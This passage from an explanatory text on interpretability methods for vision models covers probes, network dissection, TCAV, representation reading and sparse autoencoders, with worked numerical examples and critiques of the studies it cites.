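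The core of the proof concerns two features that carry the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run a model that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking must put the first feature on top for one model and the second on top for the other, so no single ranking is faithful to both. The argument is sound, but it is close to a restatement of its assumption that such pairs of models exist. Caraker and colleagues checked their theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. This confirms that the conclusions follow from the axioms, but not that the axioms describe real networks. They also write that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is wrong, since Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both.

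They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The rankings order features, such as income in a credit model, by their overall importance across a dataset. The theory assumes that features fall into groups, with every pair within a group equally correlated and no correlation between groups.

Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, but they fit this description poorly. Their correlation fades gradually with distance, so they do not form separate groups. The same pixel may show a sheep in one photograph and sky in the next, so its overall importance is of little interest. A convolutional network also applies the same filters everywhere, which makes it hard for one training run to favour a particular pixel over its neighbour. If two neighbouring pixels did swap places in the ranking, a person looking at the heat map would not notice.

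The argument is more likely to apply to larger parts of an object that carry the same information. One network might recognise elephants mainly by the trunk and another, trained on the same photographs, mainly by the ears. A correct method would then give them different maps, since each map is supposed to explain one network. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging importance over at least 25 retrained models. This average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but it does not explain why the network in use made a particular decision.

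Correlation can make a faithful map misleading in another way. In Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, a model could use inputs that contained only noise to cancel the noise in the others. Statisticians call an input a suppressor variable if it helps a model without itself being associated with the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists gradients, LRP, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients among the methods that give importance to suppressor variables.

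The methods are right to do so if the map is meant to show what the model depends on, but a reader would be mistaken to take the highlighted region as evidence for the class. A classifier might use the brightness of the grass to correct for the lighting before it judges how dark an animal's coat is. A faithful map for "cow" would then highlight the grass, and a reader could easily conclude that the network associates cows with grass.

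## Testing for a named concept inside the model

A saliency map highlights pixels, so it cannot show which property of the black sheep raises the cow score. With representation-based methods, a person names a concept, such as "dark" or "striped", and tests whether the network's activations encode it and whether the class score responds to it.

### Linear probes and network dissection

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts the concept from the activations of one layer. It computes

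p = σ(w·a + b),

where a is the layer's activation vector, w and b are values learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The network's own weights stay fixed. If the probe classifies new images correctly, the layer encodes the concept in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

The test images have to be new because a layer usually has far more units than the experimenter has examples. In the Stanford layer, which has 3,072 activations, a linear classifier can almost always perfectly separate 30 random photographs from 30 others, even though nothing distinguishes the two groups.

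Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, 2017) trained linear classifiers to detect concepts at successive layers of image classifiers, then tested them on held-out images. Accuracy for colours was high throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and people rose in the later layers. The researchers treat this as only a rough guide to where a network learns a concept, since a layer may also encode concepts in ways a linear classifier misses.

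Network dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, looks for concepts in single units. It needs images in which people have outlined every region that shows the concept, for instance every striped surface. It marks the places where a unit's activation is unusually high and compares them with the outlines over the whole collection:

overlap = area in both / area in either.

If a unit responds strongly in 40 cells, the outlines cover 50 cells and 30 cells belong to both, then 60 cells belong to at least one, and the overlap is 30 / 60 = 0.5. The unit is named after the concept with the highest overlap, if that overlap is large enough. Unlike a probe, dissection shows where in the image a unit responds. But it can miss a concept that the network spreads over many units, because it doesn't combine them as a probe can.

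Neither method shows that the network uses the concept. For example, a layer might have one unit that responds to stripes and another that responds to grass, with a class score equal to twice the grass unit's activation. A probe would read stripes perfectly from the first unit, and dissection would label that unit a stripe detector, but stripes would have no effect on the class score. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes between whether a network represents a concept and whether it uses the concept for its prediction.

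### TCAV step by step

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the method that Kim and colleagues propose, adds a test of whether the class score responds to the concept. It takes five steps:

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as striped textures, and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The vector v of length 1 that is perpendicular to its boundary and points towards the concept images is the concept activation vector, a kind of concept direction.
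4. For each image x of a class, such as "zebra", multiply the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations by v: S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v.
5. Report the share of images for which S(x) is positive.

Here a(x) is the layer's activation vector for the image, and h is the part of the network that turns these activations into the class score. S(x) measures how fast the class score rises when the activations move slightly in the direction of the concept.

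The following example has a layer with two units, a concept direction v = (0.6, 0.8) and four images of the class.

| Image | Gradient of the class score | Product with v | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | Yes |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | Yes |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 | No |
| 4 | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.3 − 0.16 = 0.14 | Yes |

Three of the four products are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Only the signs count, so image 4 contributes as much as image 2 despite its much smaller product. A score near 1 means that the class score responds in the same direction for almost every image, but the response may be small. If the layer feeds directly into the class scores, the gradient is the same for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

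Any two sets of images give some vector v, even if both sets are random. Random directions score 0.5 on average, because reversing v turns every positive product negative. But a single random direction can score much higher or lower. For example, if all four gradients were (1, 0), the direction (0.6, 0.8) would score 1 and (−0.6, 0.8) would score 0.

Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of a network, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the test correctly rejected it. Among the directions that passed, "striped" was always the most important for zebras.

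A concept can pass this test even if its effect is tiny. If the 500 scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5. All 500 runs also use the same concept images. Even a fixed set of 30 random photographs will differ from other photographs in some accidental way, and that difference can push the score in the same direction in every run. A stricter check is to replace the concept images with many random sets and see whether the real concept's score stands out from theirs.

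### What TCAV found

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception v3. The results confirmed some expected links, such as "red" with fire engines and "striped" with zebras. They also showed that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", even though nobody had trained the network to recognise gender. For "dumbbell", 30 images per concept were enough to identify "arms" as more important than the other concepts tested.

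They also tried TCAV on a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the signs doctors use for that grade had high scores. For grade 1, a type of lesion more typical of grade 2 had a fairly high score, and the model often graded mild cases as 2. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the model to give that lesion less weight for grade 1.

Kim and colleagues checked TCAV against an approximate ground truth by training four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written in the picture. The captions were reliable for some networks and partly or wholly random for others. The researchers used each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to estimate how much it relied on the picture. For cabs, this accuracy and the TCAV score for the picture were both high in all four networks. For cucumbers, both rose as the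 captions became less reliable.

This is good evidence that TCAV can identify which of two very different cues matters more. It is weaker evidence that TCAV can tell similar concepts apart, such as a dark coat and a dark outline. The same networks were also used in a user study of saliency maps.

### A property instead of a place

TCAV tests a property the experimenter has named and gives one number for a whole class. Someone using RISE would have to look at many maps and judge what the red regions have in common. The sensitivity S(x) can also be computed for a single photograph. For the black sheep, an experimenter could collect pictures of dark animals, find a direction for "dark" and check whether the cow score rises along it.

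In exchange, TCAV loses information about location. Multiplying the gradient by v adds up the contributions from every position in the layer, so the result does not show which animal in the photograph the cow score responded to. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) note in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that a later method, Visual-TCAV, adds a saliency map that locates the concept.

TCAV also measures only the concepts that someone thought to test. Its scores do not add up to a total as Shapley values do, so high scores for "dark" and "four legs" don't rule out a third cue that matters more. For example, nobody would think to test for a scanner artefact that no doctor has noticed. Sparse autoencoders are one response to this gap, because they learn directions from the activations without a list of concepts.

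### Flat gradients

TCAV avoids pixel gradients, but it still relies on gradients of the class score within the network, so it inherits the saturation problem. Take the concept direction (0.6, 0.8) again and suppose that the class score is

h(a) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a·v).

For an image with activations (2, 1), a·v is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 and the class score is 1. Removing the concept would lower the score to 0, but the score is flat at this point, so S(x) is 0. TCAV counts only positive values, so if every image of the class were like this, the TCAV score would be 0, which people normally take to mean that the concept counts strongly against the class.

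The suppressor problem arises with activations as well as pixels, so the direction v also need not match how the concept changes the activations. Suppose unit 1 contains the concept plus some noise and unit 2 contains only the same noise. The best way to detect the concept is to subtract unit 2 from unit 1, which gives v = (0.71, −0.71). A class score that depends only on unit 2, with a gradient of (0, −1), has a sensitivity to the concept of 0.71, even though adding the concept to an image would change only unit 1.

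One remedy is to subtract the average activations of the random images from those of the concept images. The noise averages out, so v becomes (1, 0) and the sensitivity is correctly 0. Wenkmann and Garreau found that this method and fitted classifiers gave very similar directions in their experiments, so the problem may often be small in practice. However, they had no ground truth to show which directions were right.

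### Entangled concepts, layers and locations

A concept direction encodes whatever distinguishes the concept images from the random ones. If most of the "striped" photographs show zebras on grassland, the classifier that separates them from the random images uses both unit 1, which responds to stripes, and unit 2, which responds to grass, so v might be (0.6, 0.8). In the table above, image 2 counts as sensitive to stripes even though its class score depends only on grass. With the pure stripe direction (1, 0), the products are 1, 0, −1 and 0.5, and the TCAV score falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

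Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement. Repeating the procedure with new random images cannot reveal it if the concept photographs always show grass. The researchers give the example of a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer, where entangled concepts made the TCAV results impossible to interpret. The choice of images without the concept also substantially affected what a direction meant.

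A simple check is to rank other images by how closely their activations align with v. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by a "CEO" direction, the top three showed pinstripes. The direction evidently reflected business clothes along with whatever else the pictures of CEOs had in common.

Results also depend on the layer. Nicolson and colleagues call two concept directions consistent if adding one in an earlier layer has the same effect on every image as adding the other in a later layer. A single ReLU between the layers can make this impossible. For example, adding 1 to a unit's value raises the ReLU's output from 1 to 2 if the value was 1, but leaves the output at 0 if the value was −2. No fixed change in the later layer matches both cases, so TCAV scores from different layers can disagree without either being wrong.

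In a convolutional layer, v has a separate weight for every position in every feature map. If the example images all have stripes on the left, v may stand for "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general. Nicolson and colleagues use this effect to test whether a network treats a concept the same wherever it appears, by making a separate direction for each side of the image.

They recommend computing concept directions in several layers, comparing the directions of related concepts and checking whether the directions depend on location. To test these checks, they built *Elements*, a collection of artificial images in which the experimenter controls the colour, texture, shape and position of every object, and can therefore separate concepts that always occur together in photographs.

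A concept's direction can also depend on where the concept images come from. Wenkmann and Garreau cite a 2023 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found that different image collections could produce quite different directions for the same concept.

### Variation from run to run

A new set of random images gives a new concept direction, even when the concept images and layer stay the same. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) describe how a person might get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that, under certain conditions, the variance of the concept direction is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random images.

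Their experiments agreed with this for N from 10 to 300. They used older convolutional networks, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and models that combine images and text, including CLIP and LLaVA-1.5. The layer and software settings changed how much the results varied but not the general pattern.

In most settings, by contrast, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling or stayed roughly constant as N grew. The score depends only on the signs of the products, and some products are so close to zero that a small turn of v changes their sign. In the four-image example, turning v by 14 degrees, from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.38, 0.92), changes the products to 0.38, 0.92, 0.08 and 0.01. All four are now positive, so the score rises from 0.75 to 1.

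These borderline images also tend to change sign together, because they share the same v. If 20 of 100 images are borderline and each changes sign independently with probability 1/2, the score has a standard deviation of about 0.02. If all 20 change together, the standard deviation is 0.1.

The argument that the variance never falls requires images whose product with the limiting direction is exactly zero. If the product is only close to zero, its sign should eventually settle as N grows, perhaps far beyond the 300 images tested.

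Wenkmann and Garreau recommend getting a stable TCAV score by averaging several runs with a modest number of random images each, instead of doing one large run. Averaging s independent runs divides the variance by s. To get a stable direction, they recommend using as many random images as possible and taking the difference between the average activations for the concept images and the random images. Other researchers found this about 46 times faster than fitting a classifier. But averaging runs removes only the noise from the random images, so if the photographs chosen to represent stripes all contain grass, the average score for stripes will be stable but still wrong.

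### Auditing the concept outputs themselves

Some systems report concepts directly, for example by stating that a scan contains a lesion. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) audited two such systems on 40 photographs of the retina, ten from each of four public collections. The systems were MedSAM, which outlines regions in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, which answers questions about images. The audited concepts were lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc.

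For each photograph, they blacked out 50 different combinations of about seven patches and recorded how strongly the system reported each concept. If a concept output is faithful to the image, it should change more when more of the relevant evidence is hidden. For Qwen2.5-VL, the correlation between the change in output and the amount of evidence hidden was between 0.58 and 0.71 for blood vessels, and was statistically significant in all four collections. It was weaker for lesions and the optic disc, and not significant in any collection. For MedSAM, only three of the twelve combinations of concept and collection gave a significant result with the standard distance measure.

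They also added a date or a hospital logo to the photographs and compared the explanations before and after. The table gives the lowest and highest overlap across the four collections. An overlap of 1 means the explanations did not change.

| Concept | MedSAM, date | MedSAM, logo | Qwen2.5-VL, date | Qwen2.5-VL, logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 0.43–0.60 | 0.25–0.51 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.67–1.00 |
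| Blood vessels | 0.66–0.72 | 0.25–0.43 | 0.60–1.00 | 0.43–1.00 |
| Optic disc | 0.96–0.98 | 0.45–0.99 | 0.43–0.67 | 0.43–0.67 |

Neither system was reliable for all three concepts, so a good result for the optic disc doesn't justify trusting the same system on lesions. However, the sample is small, and the black patches again create images unlike those the model was trained on. Blood vessels spread across most of the retina, so covering almost any patch hides some of them, which may partly explain why their correlations were the most consistent.

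Mollapour and colleagues did not test TCAV or examine the models' activations. Their results show how concept outputs respond to the image, and they acknowledge that this does not prove a concept caused a model's output.

### Representation reading

Representation reading is a later method that finds concept directions without labels for individual examples. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Representation Engineering*, mainly for language models. It has three steps:

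1. Choose inputs that differ in the concept, such as more and less truthful statements.
2. Run them through the model and record the activations in one layer.
3. Subtract the activations of one input from those of another, for many pairs, and find the direction in which these differences vary most.

The last step uses principal component analysis to find a direction called the reading vector. Subtracting within pairs cancels whatever the two inputs share, so the method works best when they differ mainly in the concept. To read the concept from a new input, the software multiplies the input's activations by the reading vector. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough, although Zou and colleagues warn that with few examples the vector sometimes captures a superficial feature instead.

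They also tried the method on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Using drawings of one cartoon character, Mery, with different facial expressions, they looked for a direction between each emotion and a neutral face. They used 512 images to find the direction and 128 to test it. Accuracy was 74.2% for happiness, 73.4% for fear, 72.7% for anger, 68.8% for surprise, 61.7% for sadness and 60.9% for disgust.

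These figures are for the best of 12 layers, and Zou and colleagues do not report what accuracy guessing would give. If half the test images were neutral, guessing would give 50%. Picking the best of 12 independent sets of guesses on 128 images would then give about 57% on average, so the results for sadness and disgust are weak. The results for the other emotions are stronger, but the images show only one character, Mery, so the direction may encode the shape of Mery's mouth instead of something that carries over to other faces.

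In *Why Representation Engineering Works*, Tian, Lyu and colleagues (2025) extended the method to Idefics2-8B, a model that generates text about images. They told the model to describe a photograph as an honest or a dishonest person would, and used the difference in activations as a direction for honesty. Such a direction may partly reflect the wording of the instruction. Their theory of why these directions stay stable across layers also uses a formula for symmetric matrices, but attention matrices are generally not symmetric.

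### Changing the activations

The CLIP experiment shows only that the emotions can be decoded. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that reading a concept gives evidence only of correlation, and they describe three kinds of experiment that go further. Manipulation experiments strengthen or weaken the activity along a direction and measure the effect on the output. Termination experiments remove the activity to test whether it is necessary. Recovery experiments remove the concept and then restore the activity to test whether it is sufficient.

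Adding or subtracting v strengthens or weakens the concept. To remove it from an activation vector a, the experimenter subtracts the part of a that lies along v:

a′ = a − ((a·v) / ‖v‖²) v.

For a = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), a·v is 2 and ‖v‖² is 1, so a′ = (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The product a′·v is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so a linear probe along v no longer detects the concept.

Such interventions show whether the network uses a concept that a probe can decode. In the layer with a stripe unit and a grass unit, where the class score is twice unit 2, removing the stripe direction (1, 0) changes the activations from (2, 1) to (0, 1). The class score stays at 2, so the network does not use that direction, even if a probe can read it accurately. Removal can also reveal that the score depends on a concept when the gradient is flat. In the saturated example, S(x) was 0, but removing v lowers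 the class score from 1 to 0.

A change in the score shows that the direction matters, but not necessarily that the named concept does. If the experimenter removes the entangled direction (0.6, 0.8) from the grass network, the activations become (0.8, −0.6) and the class score falls from 2 to −1.2. This whole effect comes from grass, but the experimenter could easily conclude that the network relies on stripes.

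The value −0.6 is also a problem because a layer that ends in a ReLU never produces negative activations, so the later layers receive an input unlike any they received in training. Blacking out a patch of a photograph causes the same problem at the input. Removing a component of the same size along a random direction is a useful comparison, because an effect that also appears there has little to do with the concept.

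Redundancy can hide a concept that the model uses here too, since removing one of two stripe directions may leave the score for "zebra" unchanged. Recovery experiments can mislead for a different reason. If the experimenter removes only the part of the activations along v and then puts the same part back, the original activations return exactly, so the output must recover regardless of what v represents.

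Zou and colleagues argue that a reading method deserves more trust if its directions also control the model's behaviour. This is reasonable, but a large change along v may affect the output through a mechanism that the network seldom uses on ordinary images. If removing a "dark" direction lowered the cow score for the black sheep, that would support the black-coat explanation much better than a map could. Unlike repainting the sheep, this test depends on whether v represents darkness.

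## Finding features inside the model without naming them first

TCAV tests only the concepts that someone thought of. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite approach, which it calls reverse engineering. Researchers divide the network into parts and then work out what each part does, instead of starting with a concept and looking for the part that encodes it.

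### Feature visualisation

The obvious parts to start with are the network's units. Feature visualisation creates an image that activates one unit as strongly as possible:

x* = the image x that maximises a(x) − λR(x).

Here a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images, such as those with extreme pixel values, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The software usually starts from random noise, then repeatedly computes the gradient of this quantity with respect to the pixels and changes their values slightly in that direction. Simonyan and colleagues did the same with a class score in place of a unit's activation. The resulting image shows what the unit responds to in general and does not explain any particular decision.

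The picture can mislead because it is unlike any photograph. Suppose a unit computes

a = s + 10 × ReLU(q − 1),

where s is the amount of striped texture in the image and q is the strength of a fine speckle. If q stays below 1 in every photograph, the second term is always zero and the unit is a perfect stripe detector. But if q is 2 in random noise, raising q by 0.1 raises the activation by 1, while raising s by 0.1 raises it by only 0.1. The optimiser will mostly draw speckle, and a person looking at the picture would never guess that the unit detects stripes.

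*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) is about how unreliable feature visualisations are. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) add that these images cannot show whether the unit affects the model's behaviour. They look instead at the real photographs that activate the unit most, which at least avoids the speckle seen in feature visualisations.

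### Why single units are often the wrong parts

Real photographs reveal another problem. Sharkey and colleagues recount that researchers found many single units, in brains as well as in artificial networks, that are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of thing. A single picture of what most activates a polysemantic unit may show only one of the things it responds to. Attention heads have the same problem.

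One explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer encodes more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. This works if only a few features are active at once. In the following made-up layer, two units encode three features.

| Content of the patch | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Direction of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wool, strength 2 | −2 | 0 | (−1, 0) |
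| Grass, strength 2 | 1 | 1.73 | (0.5, 0.87) |
| Wheel, strength 2 | 1 | −1.73 | (0.5, −0.87) |

Unit 1 has the same value for grass and for a wheel, so no single name fits it. The three directions are still easy to tell apart, which makes directions better than units to search for when the goal is to find parts with one meaning each.

### Factorising activations into concepts

To find such directions, the experimenter records the activation vectors of many image patches and stacks them as the rows of a matrix A. The software then looks for an approximation

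A ≈ Z Dᵀ.

The columns of D are the directions, together called the dictionary. Each row of Z contains one patch's codes, the amounts of each direction that add up to the patch's activation vector. A person names a direction by looking at the patches with the highest codes for it.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, write several well-known methods as this one problem with different rules.

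| Method | Rule | How it describes a patch |
|---|---|---|
| ACE (K-means clustering) | One code is 1 and the rest are 0 | As an example of one concept |
| ICE (principal component analysis) | Directions are perpendicular | As positive and negative amounts of many concepts |
| CRAFT (non-negative matrix factorisation) | No negative codes or directions | As amounts that can only add up |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes the codes, most of which are 0 | As a sum of a few concepts |

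Even a perfect reconstruction does not show which concepts are right. Suppose a layer has two units and the only activation vectors, from two image patches, are (3, 1) and (1, 3). CRAFT's rule allows the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which give the first vector the codes 3 and 1. It also allows (3, 1) and (1, 3) themselves as directions, which give the first vector the codes 1 and 0. Both pairs of directions reproduce the activations exactly, but under the first pair the patches contain the same two concepts in different amounts, and under the second they share no concepts.

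### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder that turns an activation vector x into codes f(x), and a decoder that turns the codes back into an approximation x̂. Stevens and colleagues use this version:

f(x) = ReLU( W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc )

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

The matrices and the constants b are learned. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

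L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the codes).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Training uses no labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that software often fixes the length of the decoder's columns. Without this constraint, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by halving every code and doubling every column.

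The wool, grass and wheel directions form a small autoencoder if we use them as both the columns of W_dec and the rows of W_enc and set all constants to zero. For a grass patch with activations (1, 1.73), the encoder computes −1 for wool, 2 for grass and −1 for wheel. The ReLU turns these into the codes 0, 2 and 0, from which the decoder reconstructs (1, 1.73) exactly.

A patch with wool and grass, each at strength 1, has activations (−0.5, 0.87). The encoder gives 0.5 for wool, 0.5 for grass and −1 for wheel. It picks out the right features, but at half strength, because the directions overlap. The reconstruction, (−0.25, 0.43), is therefore also half the original activations. In layers with hundreds of units, directions can overlap less, which makes these errors smaller.

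A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and instead keeps only the k largest codes for each input.

If two features always occur together, training does not push the autoencoder to separate them. Suppose wool always appears with grass, both at strength 1. A single feature with the direction (−0.5, 0.87) then reproduces the patch exactly with a code of 1, while separate features need codes that add up to 2, so the penalty is lower for the merged feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* states that no method trained only to reconstruct activations can reliably separate such features without further assumptions. A feature that a person labels "sheep" may therefore stand for sheep on grass, just as a TCAV direction for "striped" may stand for stripes on grassland.

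### From an image patch to a label

Stevens and colleagues trained autoencoders with 24,576 features on two vision transformers. One was the image part of CLIP, and the other was DINOv2, which learned from images alone, without text. The ViT-B/16 version of CLIP represents each of a photograph's 196 patches with 768 numbers. The route from patches to labels has these steps:

1. Select one or more patches and take their activation vectors.
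2. Encode each vector, which leaves a small number of codes above zero.
3. Add up the codes over the selected patches.
4. Keep the features with the highest totals.
5. For each of these features, find the images in a large collection that activate it most, and name what they have in common.

One CLIP feature found this way responded to the cityscape of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responded to car accidents, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes.

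When Stevens and colleagues looked for a Brazil feature in DINOv2, they found a feature that responded to their Brazilian pictures. But the ImageNet photographs that activated it most were of lamps, so naming the feature from the Brazilian pictures alone would have given it the wrong name.

They conclude that training with text gives CLIP cultural knowledge that DINOv2 lacks. That is plausible, but an autoencoder can miss features that the model has. A linear probe trained to recognise Brazilian pictures from DINOv2's activations would be a more direct test.

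Fel and colleagues found some unexpected features in DINOv2. Among 16,000, one responded to the shadows of dogs, one to the edges of petals and one to barbers but not their clients. These are hand-picked examples, so they show what an autoencoder can find but not how good its typical feature is.

CLIP features are also less general than their names suggest. According to *Sparse CLIP* (2026), earlier researchers trained autoencoders on the space that CLIP uses for both images and text, and found that most features responded only to images or only to text. *Sparse CLIP* instead enforces sparsity while training CLIP, and reports competitive performance and features that respond to both. Because the sparsity is added during training, this method does not help someone who needs to explain a model already in use.

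The autoencoder encodes every patch separately, so each feature has a map of where it is active, which TCAV does not provide. However, the map shows where the network stores the information, which attention may have moved there from elsewhere in the photograph.

### Connecting a feature to the output

A label describes what activates a feature. To find out whether the feature affects the output, Stevens and colleagues change its code and run the rest of the model. They first record the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂. Then they change one or more codes from f to f′, decode them and add the error back:

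x′ = W_dec f′ + b_dec + e = x + W_dec(f′ − f).

As the right-hand side shows, including the error ensures that the intervention changes x only along the chosen features. If the error were left out, the output would also change because of everything the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Ablation means setting a code to zero, and steering means raising or lowering it to influence the output.

Adding the error back can leave part of a concept in the activations after its feature is ablated. In the patch with wool and grass, the code for grass is only 0.5, so ablating it changes the activations from (−0.5, 0.87) to (−0.75, 0.43). With wool alone they would be (−1, 0). Half of the grass remains because it was in the error. The model may therefore still depend on a concept even if ablating its feature has little effect.

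Ablating thousands of features one by one takes thousands of runs. A single gradient gives an estimate for all of them:

effect of feature k ≈ f_k × (∇S · d_k),

where S is the class score, f_k the feature's code and d_k its direction. This is gradient × input with features in place of pixels, so it also fails when the score is flat. If the class score in the example is −x₁, where x₁ is the activation of unit 1, wool contributes 0.5, grass contributes −0.25 and the error contributes 0.25. The total is 0.5, the correct score. A chart of the named features alone would add up to 0.25, and nothing in it would warn the reader that something was missing.

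Stevens and colleagues report that changing the features for bird markings changed the predicted species as expected. In a model that labels every region of a scene, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" without affecting the other elements. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses such features to defend against a known weakness of CLIP, which may classify a photograph as a tiger if someone writes "tiger" on it. The paper claims the best results to date against this attack.

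Ablation is stronger evidence than a list of similar-looking photographs, but as with named concepts, a change in the output does not prove that the direction's label is right. Stevens and colleagues go too far when they write that TCAV reveals only correlations, since TCAV also tests how the class score responds to the concept.

### Do two training runs agree?

An autoencoder starts training from random weights. If a different start gives different features, it is hard to claim that either set is the model's own. Fel and colleagues trained each method four times on the same DINOv2 activations, changing only the random seed. They matched the directions from two runs as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

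| Method (2,000 directions) | Variance reproduced | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder with ReLU | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Sparse autoencoder with TopK | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The two NMF methods, which are related to the one in CRAFT, find similar concepts from run to run but reconstruct poorly. TopK reconstructs well, but its concepts often differ between runs. Fel and colleagues take its average similarity of 0.54 between runs to mean, as a first approximation, that half of the concepts return and half are new. The average alone can't establish that, since it would be the same if every direction had turned by 57 degrees. Two sets of 2,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would score only about 0.1, so 0.54 is still well above chance.

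To fix this, they propose the relaxed archetypal autoencoder, which requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, plus a small correction. In practice it averages 32,000 cluster centres that represent the full data. In the example with the activation vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3), the strict version of this rule, without the correction, excludes (1, 0) and (0, 1) because neither lies between the two vectors. This leaves only one dictionary. But if the photographs always show a mixture of two real concepts whose directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the rule excludes the correct dictionary.

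Part of the improvement may also come from how the dictionary is initialised. Fel and colleagues' pseudocode sets the initial dictionary to the cluster centres. Unless they computed new centres for each seed, all runs began with the same directions.

A program that always returned the same arbitrary directions would produce perfect agreement between runs, so Fel and colleagues also checked whether the dictionaries contain the directions that a classifier's final layer uses for its classes. With about 32,000 features, the average similarity between a class direction and its closest feature rose from 0.29 for TopK to 0.50 for the relaxed archetypal version on a vision transformer, and from 0.17 to 0.56 on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. This is an improvement, but a feature that matches the "sheep" direction doesn't help to explain how the network recognises sheep.

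They also made collages of four objects, each drawn from a set of 9 to 20, and tested whether some feature indicated that each object was present. On DINOv2, TopK reached 81% accuracy and the relaxed archetypal version 94%. If the four objects are always different and equally common, always answering "absent" is right 56% of the time for a set of 9 and 80% for a set of 20. TopK's 81% is therefore less impressive than it sounds, but the archetypal version's 94% is good evidence that the constraint helps.

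The best-known measurements of disagreement come from language models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same feature in the other run, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. On the small model Pythia 160M, two TopK autoencoders with about 32,000 features shared 42% of them. On the larger Llama 3 8B, two with 131,000 features shared 30%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a run appeared in no other. In these experiments, the similarities did fall into two groups, one high and one low, as Fel and colleagues assume for DINOv2.

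Features matched across runs more often in autoencoders with ReLU than in those with TopK, in line with the results for DINOv2. They also matched more often after longer training and less often in larger dictionaries. Many features that appeared in only one run were still easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of court cases.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. This seems right. It doesn't invalidate ablation results, because removing a direction has the same effect on the output whether or not another run would have found it. But the disagreement between runs does undermine claims that a model lacks a feature, such as the claim about DINOv2 and Brazil.

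### Random networks and random autoencoders

Randomising a network's weights changes its activations, and therefore any autoencoder trained on them. A more useful test is whether you can tell from the usual quality scores that the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and trained autoencoders on both the trained and the random networks.

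A language model explained 100 features from each autoencoder, based on examples of text. It then used each explanation to judge whether the words marked in other examples were the ones that activated the feature. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between trained and random networks. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each word new random input numbers every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

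The control suggests one explanation, that a random network still passes on which word it received. An autoencoder can then find a feature for the word "lion", and a language model can describe it correctly. In that case the autoencoder isn't wrong about the random network, much as a saliency map can be right about a network with random upper layers. Heap and colleagues also found that features from random networks stayed tied to one or a few words at every depth, while those from trained networks covered more words in later layers. The usual scores don't capture this difference.

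The result does not hold everywhere, even for language models. The gap between trained and random networks was larger for the smaller Pythia models. Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that found clear differences, one on single-layer transformers and one on transformers trained on chess games.

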